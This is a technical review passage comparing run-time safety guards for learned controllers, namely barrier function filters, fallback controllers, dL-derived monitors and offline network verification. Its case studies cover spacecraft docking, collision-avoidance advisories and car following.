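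The guard was either a barrier function filter or a switch to a fallback controller. Each came in two versions, one with a formula for the safe set and one that simulated a backup controller. Hamilton and colleagues trained ten policies in each configuration and tested each policy 100 times with the guard on and 100 times with it off. The table shows the results for PPO in the two-dimensional task. The last two columns give the average number of steps with an intervention or violation, divided by the average length of a run.

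| Guard during training | Safe set from | Interventions penalised | Docked, guard on | Docked, guard off | Steps with intervention, guard on | Steps in violation, guard off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | formula | no | 96% | 23% | 88% | 92% |
| Filter | formula | yes | 93% | 80% | 39% | 39% |
| Filter | simulation | no | 96% | 19% | 88% | 93% |
| Filter | simulation | yes | 95% | 77% | 41% | 43% |
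| Fallback | formula | no | 85% | 83% | 69% | 67% |
| Fallback | formula | yes | 88% | 89% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Fallback | simulation | no | 92% | 34% | 28% | 84% |
| Fallback | simulation | yes | 73% | 46% | 18% | 36% |

Policies trained with a filter and no penalty for its interventions docked almost every time, but only because the filter kept reducing their speed. Without the filter, they broke the speed limit in more than 90% of steps and usually failed to dock. Adding the penalty restored most of the docking rate, but the policies still broke the limit in about 40% of steps.

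Training with the formula-based fallback and a penalty produced policies that hardly needed the fallback. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the fallback intervening only at the last moment, which lets the policy explore more, whereas a filter restricts commands as the system approaches the edge of the safe region. They recommend this kind of fallback for training.

The published rewards suggest that the difference may come from the size of the penalty rather than the type of guard. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, but each step above the speed limit reduced it by at least 0.1. Policies trained with the formula-based fallback and no intervention penalty had an average return of −22.5 when tested with the guard on. With 242 interventions per run, the return can only be that low if the guard let the spacecraft slightly exceed the limit in most of those steps. If the speeding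 penalty also applied during training with the intervention penalty, as the paper's list of rewards implies, it gave the policy a strong incentive to slow down. The two-dimensional fallback based on simulation shows no sign of such violations, and there the intervention penalty removed only about a fifth of the interventions. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work.

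Chance also had a large effect on the results. Each of the four batches in the two-dimensional task included ten policies trained with a penalty for violations but no guard. The type of guard therefore cannot explain differences between these policies, yet their docking rate when tested without a guard ranged from 68 to 93 per cent between batches. Differences of 10 or 20 points in the table thus mean little, but a drop from 96 to 23 per cent is too large to dismiss as chance. The policies trained with a penalty and no guard broke the speed limit in only about one step per run, and Hamilton and colleagues rank this way of training as the most effective overall.

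Recording the executed command worked badly with PPO. In the two-dimensional task, these policies docked in at most 2 per cent of runs, whatever the guard. On the pendulum, the guard intervened in 28 of 200 steps on average, and without it the pendulum left the permitted range after about 65 steps. These results do not contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, whose method adds the corrections to the policy's output instead of changing the recorded command. The SAC policies, trained with rewards designed for PPO, rarely docked under any method, with or without a guard, so their results are little evidence about docking.

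In three dimensions, the simulation-based filter changed the command at almost every step. Policies trained without a filter docked in 80 per cent of runs on their own but in only 3 per cent with this filter switched on. Since these policies had not trained with the filter, the cause is probably the filter itself, for example a safe set that was far too small.

### Two experiments from 2026

*Learning When to Act* (2026) trains a policy to choose both a command and how long to hold it. Longer holds are better because they require less communication. Removing both the run-time guard and the intervention penalty from training reduced the average time between updates from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. The cart and the quadrotor also strayed further from their targets. Training with the guard and penalty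 therefore improved what the policy learned, unlike in many of the docking results.

In a variant with a fixed holding time, the guard overrode the policy in 80.6 per cent of the pendulum's steps, so the system mostly ran on a conventional linear controller. A successful run with this many overrides is evidence about the guard but provides little evidence about the learned policy.

Lin and Xu weight the filter's corrections by their effect on long-term reward. Their quadrotor experiment also used a controller with a learned component. The controller planned 20 steps of 0.1 seconds ahead, and the filter kept the quadrotor away from spherical obstacles. Near the obstacles, the weighted filter followed the reference path more closely than the ordinary one. Lin and Xu report the results as plots, without crash counts or intervention rates. Their filter contains a slack variable that can relax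 the barrier condition, so the quadratic program alone does not guarantee safety.

### Choosing only among permitted commands

When a learned policy has only a few discrete actions, a guard using a proof-derived monitor can try the policy's other actions before resorting to the fallback. Such a policy usually assigns a probability to each action. *Justified speculative control*, introduced by Fulton and Platzer in 2018, tests the actions against the ModelPlex controller monitor and takes the most probable one that passes. Suppose a policy gives accelerating a probability of 0.6, holding speed 0.3 and braking 0.1, and the monitor rejects only accelerating. This method would hold speed, whereas a guard with a braking fallback would brake.

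The guard can also be active during training. The learning algorithm then credits the same action that the system executes, because that action is selected from the policy's own options. But training never includes the results of forbidden actions, so the policy might not avoid them without the guard.

The method restricts the policy to the dL model's list of safe actions only while a model monitor finds that the environment behaves as the model predicts. Otherwise, the list has no justification, and the policy may choose any action.

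### Verifying the network against the monitor formula

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use the monitor formula before deployment instead of at runtime. If g is the function that the network computes and J is the loop invariant from the safety proof, their method, VerSAILLE, requires a proof that

J(x) → monitor(x, g(x))

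for every state x. For the tank with m = 1 litre and ε = 2 seconds, this means that whenever 0 ≤ x ≤ 1,

−1 ≤ g(x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

A network that always outputs 0.2 fails, because the upper bound at x = 0.8 is 0.1. A network that computes 0.4 max(0, 1 − x) passes.

The dL proof already covers the motion of the water, so the verifier only has to examine the network's inputs and outputs. This avoids the errors that reachability analysis accumulates as it follows the system from one control step to the next. If the check succeeds, the network keeps the modelled system safe indefinitely, and a controller monitor would never reject its commands. The result still depends on the model, so a model monitor remains useful. Retraining the network requires a new check, but not a new dL proof.

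Ordinary neural network verifiers can't handle most monitor formulas because they require linear constraints in a standard form. A stopping distance contains the square of the speed, and a monitor with several branches contains many combinations of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm called Mosaic, which encloses each nonlinear constraint between linear ones and divides the input space into pieces, each with a single set of linear conditions. An ordinary verifier then searches each piece for counterexamples. The linear approximation can produce false counterexamples, so Mosaic checks each one against the original formula with an exact solver. This is feasible because a ReLU network is linear within each counterexample region, so the only unknowns are the network's few inputs.

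The main case study concerns neural networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, with a separate network for each previous advisory. An earlier dL proof supplied the control envelope. Simply rewriting the resulting formulas into standard form could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000.

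Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks for encounters with an aircraft in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before the two would meet. The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, after 21 and 17 minutes. The other six failed. Finding the first counterexample took between about 2 and 83 minutes per network, and listing all the counterexample regions, which numbered from 5,259 to 49,428 per network, took 3.7 to 5.5 hours. In one example, the network first advises a climb and then reverses to a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

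The two successful proofs do not cover the advisory that reports no conflict, and a less complete search found counterexamples for both networks when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

The other two case studies were smaller. For adaptive cruise control, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its counterexamples. For a Zeppelin steering through wind, Teuber and colleagues trained a controller that performed very well on average, but verification showed it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

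### A neural car with and without its monitor

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used one monitor formula in all three ways: with a fallback, to restrict the choice of actions, and for offline verification. The controlled car follows another in a single lane. The loop invariant is the same kind of stopping condition as in Strauss and Mitsch's model of two cars. KeYmaera X checked the main safety proof for this case in about 15 seconds.

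The network computes three scores, and the highest determines whether the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. The original envelope allows any safe acceleration. A further proof therefore shows that a controller with these three actions, restricted by the same safety tests, does only what the envelope allows.

The simulator, highway-env, did not match its written specification. Its "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s instead of applying the brakes, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network whose actions set the acceleration directly.

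This network performed flawlessly in the simulator's normal traffic. Offline verification, which took 3.6 hours, nevertheless found 14,917 regions in which the network chose an unsafe action. Simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented the crashes in normal traffic. Cars in the training traffic had rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

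Prebet and colleagues then simulated 1,000 runs in which the front car made an emergency stop and the car controlled by the network had only its minimum braking power. All runs started from states in which a crash was avoidable.

| Guard | Average reward | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| Monitor with braking as the fallback | 16.47 | 0% |
| Monitor that restricts the choice of actions | 16.47 | 0% |

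The reward was nearly as high as the 17.63 that the unguarded network earned in normal traffic. The two guards performed equally well here, but the car held its speed in 6.3 per cent of steps with restricted choice and never did with the fallback. Prebet and colleagues do not report how often either guard intervened.

The proof covers these runs only in part. The simulator departed from the dL model so often that a full model monitor would have stopped restricting actions in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the state satisfied the invariant. They also had to loosen the invariant's speed bounds because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them. The absence of crashes is thus an experimental result for this simulator, and the theorem supporting it is about a somewhat different system.

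For a second network, the training was changed so that 80 per cent of runs began in states satisfying the invariant. At each control step, a car in traffic also had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop. The second network was smaller than the first, with two layers of 16 neurons, and had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car.

Verification took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations from one state in each region led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 when the front car braked. These figures are not crash rates, because the starting states came from a search for failures. They show that 1,000 successful runs can reveal little about the rare states in which a guard is needed.

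In 221 of these simulations, the car would have crashed even under full braking, which the dL proof rules out. The simulator's time step caused these crashes. They disappeared with a finer step, while almost all the crashes caused by the network's actions remained.

### The monitor conditions on a conventional controller

For comparison, the steering and speed controller in Ishii's Autoware study is not learned. It steers towards a point on the planned path and corrects speed errors with a standard feedback rule. Ishii checked recorded simulations of drives through Tokyo against the conditions of a dL proof about reaching waypoints, but did not enforce them.

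With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, 9.4 per cent of the recorded stretches in the simple simulator failed the proof's starting condition, and another 6.8 per cent violated a later condition. In the more detailed simulator, the figures were 11.2 and 11.5 per cent. The car also missed its waypoint in more than four-fifths of the stretches with later violations. Some of these violations came from accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s², above the monitor's limit of 1.5 m/s².

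The tolerance strongly affected the number of violations. When Ishii reduced the position tolerance to 0.05 metres, the share of stretches with a later violation rose to about 27 per cent in the simple simulator and 44 per cent in the detailed one. Raising the speed tolerance from 0.8 to 3.2 m/s made violations slightly rarer, but the car still reached its waypoint in more than half of the stretches with a violation. An online guard with a fallback would have interrupted those drives unnecessarily.

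### No common test

None of these studies uses a barrier function filter and a dL-derived monitor on the same task. The docking experiments come closest because they used a filter and a fallback on the same spacecraft, but the test that triggered the fallback did not come from a dL proof.

In separate experiments, the filter of Cheng and colleagues and the monitor of Prebet and colleagues both prevented every collision in tasks where the unguarded learner almost always crashed. These results do not show which guard is better. Cheng and colleagues counted collisions during training, under noise and with a model that the filter was still improving. Prebet and colleagues tested a finished network against a front car that always made an emergency stop. The rewards also measure different things, and neither group reports how often its guard intervened.

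A direct comparison would be feasible for one car following another. The same stopping-distance formula can serve as the filter's h and as the monitor's loop invariant, so both guards could protect the same safe set. Both would need to be tested with the same policy, starting states, sampling period and bound on model error. Researchers could then count collisions and interventions, measure how much each guard changes the commands, and test the policy again with the guard removed.
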